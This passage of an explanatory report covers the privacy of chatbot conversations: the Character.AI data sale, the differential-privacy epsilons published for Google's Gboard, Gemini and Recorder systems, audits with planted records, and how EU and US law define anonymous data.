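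Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user profile and an IP address, and some users had risk scores. The buyer could have resold the data and ignored requests to delete it, although Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

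The terms improved at the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. Accounts and chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using it, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

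Excluding minors meets one of the main objections, but only for users Character.AI knows are under 18. For adults, the company writes that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards but mentions no binding limit on what the buyer may do with their chats. A privacy analyst quoted by Smalley expected the old privacy policy to bind the buyer unless users agreed to a change, while the attorneys general read the November terms as freeing the buyer from that policy. Whether the old policy applies may depend on the conditions the judge attaches to the sale.

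De-identification doesn't help in a sale like this, because the new owner needs to know which chats belong to which account. The sale also includes Character.AI's models. If the company had trained them with differential privacy, the guarantee would still hold for those models under the new owner. But the buyer could train another model on the same chats without adding noise, and the users would then have no finite total ε. A seller that had kept to a privacy budget could protect it only by making the buyer agree to it too.

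### Measures that protect the stored chats

Early deletion protects chats from every later reader. If the vet starts ten conversations a week, a company that keeps chats for five years holds about 2,600 of hers at any time, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds about 43. Differential privacy works well with early deletion. If the company destroys every copy of the chats after training, only the model is left, and the guarantee covers it. To enforce a privacy budget, the company then needs to keep only each user's total ρ, which contains nothing the user wrote. A lawsuit can interrupt deletion, however, because the company may have to preserve chats as evidence.

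Access control limits which employees can open chats, and a log of each access helps the company catch misuse. However, a new owner of the company can change the access rules.

Encryption makes stored files unreadable without a key. If the company holds the key, it can still read the chats and can comply with a court order to produce them. If only the user's device holds the key, the company cannot read the user's saved history or train on it, but new messages still have to reach the chatbot in readable form.

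Secure hardware can narrow that gap. It runs a program in a sealed part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot normally inspect, and the user's device can check which program is running before it sends a message. However, the user has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

Noise added on the user's device protects her true answer even from the company, but it suits simple statistics, not conversations.

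The table shows whether each measure would keep the vet's chats from four kinds of reader.

| Measure | Staff and contractors | Thief who copies the stored files | Court | New owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | No | No | No | No |
| Deletion after 30 days | Older chats only | Older chats only | Older chats only, unless the company has to preserve them | Older chats only |
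| Access control | Yes, except authorised readers | Only if he cannot get around it | No | No |
| Encryption, company holds the key | Only those without access to the key | Yes, unless he also steals the key | No | No |
| Encryption, only the user holds the key | Saved chats | Saved chats | Saved chats | Saved chats |
| Secure hardware | During processing | No, if the company also stores readable copies | No, if the company also stores readable copies | Until the owner changes the program |
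| Noise on the device | Statistics only | Statistics only | Statistics only | Statistics only |

A company can combine several of these measures with private training. The vet's device could encrypt her chats so that only a DP-SGD program inside secure hardware can read them. The program would release the noisy model and then delete the chats. Staff could not read that copy, and a court or a buyer could not obtain it once it was deleted. This would not protect any other copy the company keeps for memory, safety checks or advertising.

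## Published epsilons and how to check them

Google has built a system in which phones encrypt users' data, only approved programs inside secure hardware can read it, and only noisy results leave the hardware. Google uses the system for its phone keyboard and voice recorder, but has not reported using it to train its Gemini chatbot. Most of the ε values AI companies have published for user interactions come from Google. The table lists them alongside a similar programme at Apple, for which Apple gives no numbers.

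| System | Privacy unit | ε | δ | Period covered | Whom users have to trust | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard language models, from 2023 | Device | 4.49 to 13.69 | 10⁻¹⁰ | One training run | Google | Privacy loss from tuning, total across models |
| Study of Gemini image chats, 2026 | Conversation | At most 0.04 | 0 | One study of 90 days of chats | Google | Sampling rate |
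| Topics in Pixel Recorder, 2025 | One upload or one user (Google's descriptions differ) | 1 | Not given | Not given | Makers of the secure hardware | δ and period |
| Apple Intelligence trends | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Apple's software on the device | All the numbers |

### Keyboard models

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to suggest the next word and to rank possible words as people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how Google trains them. In each round, at least 6,500 phones each compute a change to the model from their own text, clip it to a fixed maximum length and send it to Google, which sums the changes and adds noise. Clipping limits the combined effect of all the text on a phone, so the privacy unit is the device, and someone with two phones counts as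 two units.

Google cannot draw the random batches that DP-SGD needs, because a phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection. Google instead uses a related method, DP-FTRL, whose ε depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it takes part again. A timer makes each phone wait, usually for two to six days, before it can take part again.

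The next-word models all use the same noise multiplier, but their values of ε differ widely. In one US English model, a phone could take part at most twice, at least 622 rounds apart, and ε is 4.49. In Portugal, only about 830,000 phones were available, and each could take part up to eight times, at least 54 rounds apart. The ε there is 13.69.

Differential privacy reduced these models' accuracy only slightly. US users picked suggestions from the model with ε = 4.49 0.3% less often than those from a neural network trained without differential privacy. But the models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, compared with VaultGemma's one billion, so the result may not hold for chatbots.

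Each published ε covers one training run and leaves out the privacy loss from tuning and from choosing which version to release. A phone may also contribute to several models. For German, the next-word model has ρ = 0.48 and the word-ranking model has ρ = 0.89. A phone that contributes to both has a total ρ of 1.37, or an ε of about 11.5, compared with 9.01 for the word-ranking model alone.

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports later models with ε ranging from 4.84 for English to 11.58 for Spanish in Mexico. By May 2025, Google had replaced all of Gboard's older federated language models with differentially private ones.

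In the newest version, phones upload encrypted training text, and the training program runs inside secure hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can use each phone's text equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. This reduced ρ from 0.641 for a production model to 0.215, equivalent to lowering ε from about 7.5 to 4.1. The drawback is that users' text now leaves their phones, though encrypted.

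### Chat analysis with and without an epsilon

To learn what people use a chatbot for, Google researchers built Urania, which sorts conversations into topics and describes each one. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, set out the steps:

1. Convert each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Find the centres of groups of similar conversations with a differentially private algorithm.
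3. Estimate the size of each group with added noise, and drop those below a threshold.
4. Have a language model choose up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and count them with added noise.
5. Have a language model describe each group from its most common keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the values for steps 2, 3 and 4. The vet's letter to her bank can raise at most five keyword counts, each by one, and the model that writes the descriptions never receives the letter. If Google builds the keyword list from private chats, that step needs its own share of the privacy budget.

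Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, does a similar job without differential privacy. A language model is told to summarise each conversation without personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, keeps only large groups and writes a joint description of each. Another model rates the results for privacy. Clio's creators wrote that, because the descriptions are so rich, "it is difficult to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy". Liu and colleagues object that Clio's protection depends on how well language models follow instructions, which may change between versions.

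An attacker can also get around a minimum group size. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations and an attacker sends 99 from fake accounts, all about a large-animal vet on a small island who wants to sell her practice. If Clio groups them with the vet's letter, the group meets the minimum, and its description might mention her Parkinson's. Clio's instructions to omit personal details and its privacy rating might still prevent this. With Urania, ε would still limit the effect of her own letter, even with the fake conversations in the data.

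*CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from descriptions like Clio's. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that dropping small groups is not enough protection on its own.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified copy of Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence against Clio, since the difference is small and the researchers had to build their own copy because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. In one comparison, language models used as judges chose Urania's descriptions up to 70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords make summaries shorter and clearer.

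Google has since used Urania on real chats. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, without reading any prompts or looking at any images. They report ε ≤ 0.04 and δ = 0 for all their statistics combined, with one conversation as the unit of privacy. A user with 50 such conversations would have a total ε of at most 2.

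This is by far the smallest ε in the table, probably in large part because of random sampling. At ε = 0.04, the Laplace noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 35, which would obscure the study's smallest groups, at about 50 conversations each. Tucker-Ray and colleagues drew a random sample, which lowers ε, but do not give the sampling rate. If it was 1%, an overall ε of 0.04 would correspond to an ε of about 1.6 for a conversation that an observer knows is in the sample. At 0.1%, it would be about 3.7.

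The study also overstates its guarantee by calling it "impossible" for the language model to reveal sensitive data, since no ε above zero makes disclosure impossible. The study's ε also doesn't cover other studies of Gemini chats, such as Google's ATLAS, which used 15 million de-identified interactions.

Calliope, a newer system from Google, replaces Urania's numerical grouping with keywords. It adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps the keywords whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The noise cannot exceed the threshold, so a keyword that appears in no conversation cannot pass. A keyword from a single conversation passes only if the noise takes its largest possible value, which happens with probability at most δ. With a very small ε, few or no keywords may pass, and the language model then has to generate topics from general knowledge. These may still look sensible, so a reader cannot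 tell from the topics alone how much they reflect real chats.

### Voice recordings and Apple's trend statistics

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarises speech. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Inside secure hardware, a language model assigns each transcript to a topic such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and another program releases noisy counts of the topics.

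*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives a "user-level ε = 1" for its example, and *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) repeats it. But the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), defines the unit of privacy protection as one upload from a device. The two descriptions agree only if each user uploads once in the period covered, and Google does not give that period. If a phone uploads ten transcripts separately, its owner's total ε is 10.

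To find common Apple Intelligence prompts, Apple polls each opted-in phone on whether a particular fragment has appeared on it, and the phone sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. Apple gives no ε for these polls, but writes that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

The number of users a term needs to stand out from the noise does not determine ε. Suppose each phone gives a yes-or-no answer by randomised response. With 10,000 phones and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 96 people, so a term would need about 290 users to stand out by three standard deviations. With a million phones and ε = 4, it would need about 410. Both are "hundreds of people", but an observer who starts out 50% sure of one person's answer could become 73% sure in the first case and 98% sure in the second.

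In its privacy information for users, Apple refers to "privacy-preserving techniques", a phrase that could cover methods with no ε at all.

### No published epsilon for a leading chatbot

No company appears to have published an ε for training a leading chatbot's main model on users' chats. OpenAI and Anthropic give none in their descriptions of training. Google's published figures cover keyboard models, usage statistics and VaultGemma, which it trained on web pages, code and articles. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on user interactions.

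Microsoft has used differential privacy for statistics on Windows apps since 2017, but these are not chats. Meta runs language models for some WhatsApp features on secure hardware, which does not by itself provide an ε.

This is evidence from silence, so a company could still be training this way without saying so. That seems unlikely, because the company would lose a selling point. It would also have had to use differential privacy to train, or at least fine-tune, a model far larger than any known example.

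### Whether large epsilons mean anything

Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, argue that large values of ε are meaningless. They say companies choose them to get useful results while still claiming differential privacy, even though the guarantee no longer protects anyone. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, are more lenient about machine learning. They call the guarantee strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak at best above that.

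Randomised response supports the critics, since at ε = 8 it hardly disguises a user's true answer.

Gboard is evidence for the more lenient view. Its published values of ρ allow a more precise calculation than ε would, because they describe how Gaussian noise behaves at every level of risk. The table shows how well an attacker who sees every noisy update could at best tell whether a phone took part.

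| Gboard model | ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives, from ε alone | The same limit, from ρ | Highest share of correct guesses at even odds, from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 4.49 | 89% | 5.3% | 64% |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 13.69 | Over 99.99% | 35% | 83% |

The limits differ so much because Google calculated ε for a δ of one in ten billion. With Gaussian noise, an observer can get very strong evidence about a phone only in extremely rare cases. ε describes those cases, and a typical result reveals much less. The Portuguese model fails the test of ε ≤ 10, but an attacker still could not reliably tell who took part, which is far better protection than randomised response gives at ε = 8.

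A cut-off at ε = 1 or 10 is a poor test unless the reader also knows what kind of noise the company used. If a company publishes only a large ε, critics are right that users have no formal reason to feel protected. But a large ε can be compatible with useful protection for one model if the company also publishes ρ or the full trade-off between true and false positives.

Defenders of large epsilons also point out that real attacks usually do much worse than the theory allows, partly because attackers normally see only the finished model. But attacks improve. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted test records in the data used to fine-tune a small language model without differential privacy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack found 4.2% of the records when they were of an earlier kind, and 49.6% when they were designed to be easier to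 detect. A company that had chosen its noise level to withstand the earlier test would have badly underestimated what a model can reveal.

### Reading the claim and the code

The first check is whether the claim is complete. Near and colleagues, in NIST's guidelines, arrange the questions to ask about a claim in a pyramid, with each level depending on those below. The top level holds the most direct measures of the guarantee, including ε and the privacy unit. The middle holds things that can undermine it, such as a faulty algorithm. The bottom holds underlying conditions, such as security and how an organisation collects its data. The guidelines also list "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST supplements the guidelines with flow charts, interactive tools and sample code, but does not set a single acceptable ε.

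The Recorder figure has a problem at the top of the pyramid, because Google describes the privacy unit in two ways. The Gemini study's weak point is at the bottom, because Google holds the original chats whatever the ε of its statistics.

Cheu and colleagues give an example of how an intermediate step in Google's system could leak private information. The system sets its noise level according to how many topics a typical upload contributes to. If it used the exact 83rd percentile, an attacker could surround Alice's upload with 82 fake uploads that each contribute to one topic and 17 that each contribute to two. Alice's would then be number 83 of 100 in order of size, so the noise level would reveal whether she contributed to one topic or two. The system therefore also adds noise when it estimates the percentile, and uses separate uploads for that step.

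Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can read the code and know that the company runs it. Google's system for Gboard and Recorder provides evidence of both. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log contains the software that manages the decryption keys and a policy naming the programs that may read the data. For Recorder, the policy also fixes ε and δ and limits how many times a program may use each upload. The secure hardware attests which program is running, and the key software releases keys only to programs that match the policy.

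Daly and colleagues describe a limit on where training can restart after a crash, which an outside reader could check. Suppose a training program releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It may restart from a copy saved at any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. Restarting from round 190 would release the round 200 model a second time with fresh noise, and anyone comparing the two versions would learn more than ε allows.

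This kind of evidence can support a claimed ε, whereas attacks on a finished model can only refute it or fail to refute it. Secure hardware has known weaknesses, however, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge further limits in their system. It does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses, and outsiders cannot verify when it deletes uploads.

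### Audits with planted records

An audit tests the guarantee by attacking it. The auditor trains many models with a test record and many without it, then tries to tell them apart. The limit on membership inference, rearranged, gives the smallest ε that could explain the result:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the record as used for 300 of the models trained with it and 10 of the others. The rates are 30% and 1%, so ε would have to be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, ignoring δ. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers this bound to about 2.7. The audit refutes a claim of ε = 2 but is compatible with a claim of ε = 4.

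Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Debugging Differential Privacy* to audit open-source code for a new private training method, tested on images of handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21. Their attack showed with more than 99.99999999% confidence that ε was at least 2.79, so the code broke the guarantee despite a mathematical proof. Chourasia and colleagues' tests of Apple's software show that such failures also occur in products people use every day.

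Training thousands of large language models for an audit would be far too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares many test records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, she guesses which were included, and may skip any she is unsure about. If δ is zero, she can do no better than if each guess were right with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

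At ε = 1, this probability is 73.1%. If she makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the chance of doing that well if ε were really 1 is less than one in 30,000. At 95% confidence, ε is at least about 1.6.

A company that publishes a large ε is making a weaker promise, and its claim is also much harder to refute. Even if she got all 100 guesses right, she could rule out only values below about 3.5. To refute a claim of ε = 8, she would need about 8,900 guesses, all correct.

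For language models, the lower limits on ε found by attacks are still well below the theoretical upper limits. Panda and colleagues obtained a lower limit of about 1 for a model trained with a claimed ε of 4. The true ε could be between about 1 and 4, or above 4 if the developer made a mistake that the attack did not reveal.

No audit can prove a claimed ε, because the definition covers every possible attack, every set of outputs and every pair of neighbouring datasets, and an audit tests only some of them. A program could protect every test record and still publish the vet's letter if its code contained an error triggered only by her unusual spelling. A successful audit also applies only to the version tested.

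The test records must match the privacy unit. Planting single messages tests a per-message guarantee, but to test a per-user guarantee, the auditor has to create whole accounts with many conversations.

Outsiders could attempt this without the company's help. They could write distinctive conversations for 1,000 test accounts, toss a coin for each account to decide whether to send them, and later guess from the new model's outputs which conversations had been sent. If they guessed more accurately than the claimed epsilon allows, they would have refuted the company's user-level claim, even without knowing which chats it selected for training. They would learn little if they did no better than chance, because the company might have filtered out all their chats. Guessing well would also be harder if the chatbot returned only text, since the best attacks use the probabilities that a model assigns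 to words.

### A public register

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!*, found little agreement among practitioners on how to choose ε. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organisations would publish the values they use and other details of their systems. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could ask why one company needed a much larger ε than another for a similar task.

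The researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps a commonly used, informal list on his blog, Ted is writing things, of the ε and privacy unit of systems that organisations have described publicly. One entry has ε = 2.64 per user per day, and another, for Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, has ε = 2 per user per week. These values can't be compared directly because the first adds up to about 18.5 over a week.

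A list of published epsilons depends on what companies choose to publish, and nobody has to correct an entry when a system changes. For example, Desfontaines notes that Google used some additional privacy budget to update the first system but did not state exactly how much.

Google's public log partly solves this problem for Recorder. Phones upload data only under policies that appear in the log, so Google cannot change Recorder's ε without leaving a public record. The log does not total a person's privacy loss across products, and it does not cover the chats that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic use for training.

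## Anonymity in data protection law compared with differential privacy

A company can prove its ε and still not know whether the law treats its data as anonymous. This matters a lot in the EU because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. A company can keep such data indefinitely and use it for new purposes, and nobody has a right to have it deleted.

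The most detailed account of the test is in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and invited public comments until 30 October. The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

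### Who could identify the person

Under the guidelines, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if nobody relevant can identify the person they relate to. Identifying someone means distinguishing her from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently. A description such as "the island's large-animal vet" is enough, even without a name.

For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identifying someone by means that people are reasonably likely to use must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. The EDPB lists factors such as cost, time, technology and the availability of other information. The people who might try to identify someone include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and cybercriminals. A legal ban on identifying people can make an attempt unlikely, but the EDPB does not count a contract as a legal ban. A company therefore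 cannot make chats anonymous just by having its contractors promise not to identify anyone.

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, confirmed in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a random code that only the SRB could match to a person. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data.

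The court held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key to the codes. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as cross-checking. If Deloitte passed them to someone who could identify the authors, they would be personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient.

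The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their data. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so only the SRB's ability to identify people mattered.

A chat company gains little from this ruling while it keeps the original chats. Even if it copies the vet's letter into a training set without her user ID, it can search its customer records for the same sentences and find her account, so the copy is still personal data for the company. The copy is also personal data for a contractor who rates answers on the company's behalf, because the EDPB judges a contractor's data from the perspective of the company that instructs it. Whether the same text is personal data for an independent research institute would depend on the institute's own means of identifying her, which might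 include a language model with web search.

### The three criteria applied to stored chats

The guidelines contain three criteria. If data meet all of them, a company can safely treat the data as anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** means that the data contain no unique combination of details relating to one person. A record is everything in the data that is known to relate to the same person. The vet's chats form one large record if the company groups them under a random code, and a smaller record for each conversation if it doesn't. Her letter fails the test either way, as would almost any long conversation.

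**No Linkage** means that nobody can connect the data to other information about the same person. The vet's letter fails this test once the local newspaper reports that her practice is for sale. Changing some details does not reliably prevent this. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

**No Inference** means that nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about someone. A reader who recognises the vet can conclude that she has Parkinson's.

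Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, so the company has to examine whether the failure lets someone identify a person. A request for a recipe may have unique wording and still not identify anyone. But a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a company that stores the recipe request and the vet's letter together has to treat the collection as containing personal data.

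An attack counts as successful even if it identifies only one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to act on it. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the attack does not violate No Inference.

By this standard, the experiments with language models are strong evidence against calling masked chats anonymous. Wen and Li verified matches for only 3.4% of real interviews, but one reliable match is enough. The system that Lermen and colleagues built can withhold low-confidence answers, so its user has reason to trust the names it gives. A company would also struggle to argue that a search costing a few dollars takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further.

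The EDPB also writes in the guidelines that companies should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified. Many engineers call any text "de-identified" once they have removed the names, so a description that is accurate in that sense could still mislead users by the EDPB's standard.

### Inferences with and without one person's data

The No Inference criterion comes closest to differential privacy. An inference violates this criterion only if it is about one identifiable person, could affect her rights or interests, and relies on the data under examination. It must also be an inference that could not be drawn from general knowledge or from facts about the wider population.

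In one example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. That conclusion is about Connor, but it doesn't turn the original sentence into personal data. In another, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and infers that a new applicant with those attributes is a high risk. The old loan data can still meet the criterion, because the applicant was never in the data. Dwork's example of Mary, whose insurer learns from a study that smoking causes cancer, follows the same reasoning.

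Paragraph 71 of the guidelines gives three ways to check whether an inference relies on someone's data. A company can trace how the inference was reached. If an automated system is too opaque for that, the company can produce a second version of its output without the person's records and see whether the inference still works. If the original data no longer exist, the company can show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

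Footnote 43 expresses the second method in symbols. D is the original dataset, D′ is a copy without any data relating to a man called John Smith, and A is the anonymisation process. If an inference about Smith works in the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from data about the general population, not from his own.

Differential privacy compares the same two outputs, although the EDPB does not use the term in its discussion of inference. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, notes that they contain no advice on when to use differential privacy or any other technique. The two tests differ in several ways.

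| | EDPB's comparison | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Data removed | Everything relating to the person | One privacy unit, such as a message or one user's chats |
| Permitted difference | No number | A factor of e^ε, plus δ |
| Inferences covered | Specific and meaningful ones | All |
| Attackers covered | Those with means they are reasonably likely to use | All |

The problem in the first row is the most serious one for a chat company. Suppose the company guarantees ε = 0.1 for everything a user writes. Under that guarantee, D′ omits only the vet's own chats, whereas the EDPB's version also omits what her clients and her brother wrote about her. To cover those chats too, the company would need an index of who wrote what about whom.

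The second row shows why lawyers cannot simply look up the right ε. In footnote 44, the EDPB asks whether the data lead to a significantly different belief about the person, one "on which an action could turn". Suppose an insurer rejects applicants if it puts their chance of having Parkinson's above 10%. It would put the vet's chance at 5% based on everything except her own chats. Suppose also that the company's guarantee treats it as one change to replace her chats with a version that doesn't mention the illness. Leaving δ aside, the model cannot push the insurer's estimate above 10% if ε is below about 0.75. For an applicant who starts at 9%, ε would have to be below about 0.12. The closer someone is to the cut-off, the smaller ε has to be, so no single value above zero rules out a changed decision for everyone.

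Differential privacy has a practical advantage over the EDPB's method because a proof of ε covers every user and every possible inference. The EDPB's method would require a company to retrain its model without each person in turn. DP-SGD adds random noise, so even two models trained on identical data differ. The company would therefore have to train many models with and without each person's data to separate that person's influence from chance.

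The review article *Anonymization* points out that the law also treats anonymity as a property of data in a particular context. A model's legal status can therefore change depending on who has access to it and what else they know, even though its ε stays the same.

### The trained model

In 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB said no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators therefore have to assess each model separately.

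A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used in training, the likelihood that someone extracts that person's personal data directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant for each person.

Filtering a chatbot's replies may reduce the second likelihood, but it does not protect against someone who has a copy of the model's parameters. Regulators may also expect more testing for a model that anyone can use than for one that only employees can use.

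The EDPB stresses that regulators should look for privacy techniques in training, and names differential privacy as an example. It also writes that no item on its list is conclusive. Passing a test proves only that a model resists the attacks in that test, and audits of ε have the same limitation. The company should therefore also document the model's theoretical resistance to identification. A proof of ε would suit this purpose well, since it covers attacks that nobody has tried.

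How much the proof helps depends on ε and the privacy unit. Suppose a company trains a model with ε = 0.5 covering all of a person's data. If an attack would extract the vet's diagnosis from one in 10,000 models trained without her data, it could extract it from at most 1.65 in 10,000 models trained with her data, plus δ. A regulator could reasonably call that insignificant. VaultGemma's ε = 2 covers only a single sequence. If someone's illness appears in 13 sequences, the general rule gives no guarantee, so the company would need other evidence.

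An attacker may also have several models to compare. If a company has trained eight models on the same users' chats, the relevant figure is the total ε for all eight, even if the company asks the regulator about only the newest.

Private fine-tuning alone cannot make a model anonymous either, because the EDPB's test covers everyone whose personal data went into training, including people on web pages that the developer used for ordinary pretraining.

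The EDPB considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data in new prompts. It would also apply to the stored chats and to the training itself, because turning personal data into anonymous data is a use of personal data and needs a legal basis.

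### A theorem about singling out

The GDPR's explanatory text mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defines part of this idea mathematically and proves that differential privacy prevents singling out in that sense.

In their version, an attacker sees a procedure's output and then writes a description, such as "a vet with Parkinson's who co-owns a practice with her brother". The attacker isolates someone if the description fits exactly one person in the original data.

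Isolation alone proves little, because it can happen by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, and an attacker can write it without seeing any output. Cohen and Nissim therefore focus on descriptions so specific that they would almost never fit anyone in the data by chance. They call a procedure secure if seeing its output does not make an attacker significantly better at isolating people with such descriptions.

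Their proof uses a link between privacy and overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data much better than new data from the same population. A description that fits one person in the data and almost nobody outside is a form of overfitting, and differential privacy limits this. For very specific descriptions in a dataset of n people, the limit is approximately:

attacker's success rate ≤ e^ε × success rate by chance + nδ

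Suppose a dataset has one record for each of a million people, and the description would fit a random record with a probability of one in a trillion. It would isolate someone by chance about once in a million attempts. If δ is also one in a trillion, the limit on this probability is about 3.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 3,000 in a million at ε = 8. But if δ is one in a million, nδ equals 1 and the formula sets no limit.

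Cohen and Nissim also examined k-anonymity, an older technique that makes each record identical to at least k − 1 others, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. They found that it typically allows singling out, because the description a group shares is often so detailed that it fits those k people and hardly anyone else. With k = 10, an attacker can add a condition that one person in ten meets, such as a range of birthdays. The combined description fits exactly one member of the group about 39% of the time.

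This contradicts the 2014 opinion, in which the EDPB's predecessor concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, and that with differential privacy it "may not" be a risk. Cohen and Nissim make a convincing case that the regulators had the two techniques the wrong way round, but their theorem does not prove that differentially private data are anonymous in law:

- **Other ways to identify people.** They regard security against singling out as necessary for anonymity but not sufficient, because linkage and inference remain.
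- **Independent records.** The theorem assumes that each record is a separate random draw from a population. Chats between family members, or by several clients of the same vet, do not fit this assumption.
- **Repeated releases.** Procedures that are each secure against singling out can fail when someone combines their outputs. One exact count is secure by their definition, for example, but a large enough set of counts can isolate a person.

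Their definition works better for rejecting weak techniques than for approving strong ones, as they acknowledge. The draft guidelines have also changed the legal test. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the first criterion used to be "No Singling Out" and now concerns unique records in the data under examination. A trained model doesn't normally contain separate records, so the argument over chatbots is more likely to be about inference.

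### The US tests

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, information is deidentified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to them. The business also has to take reasonable measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients to the same rules by contract. Since 2025, the act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so a company can't assume that the act stops covering chats once a model is trained on them.

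California's conditions resemble a three-part test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out in a 2012 privacy report. A company should take reasonable steps to de-identify data, commit publicly not to re-identify them, and require recipients to make the same commitment. The test is guidance, but the FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices, so it can take action against a company that breaks such a commitment.

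OpenAI's statement that it will not try to re-identify data matches the second part of this test. Such promises count for more under the US approach than under the EDPB's. Differential privacy could count as a reasonable measure under the first part, but the company would still have to make the promises, even though the guarantee from differential privacy does not depend on anyone keeping them.

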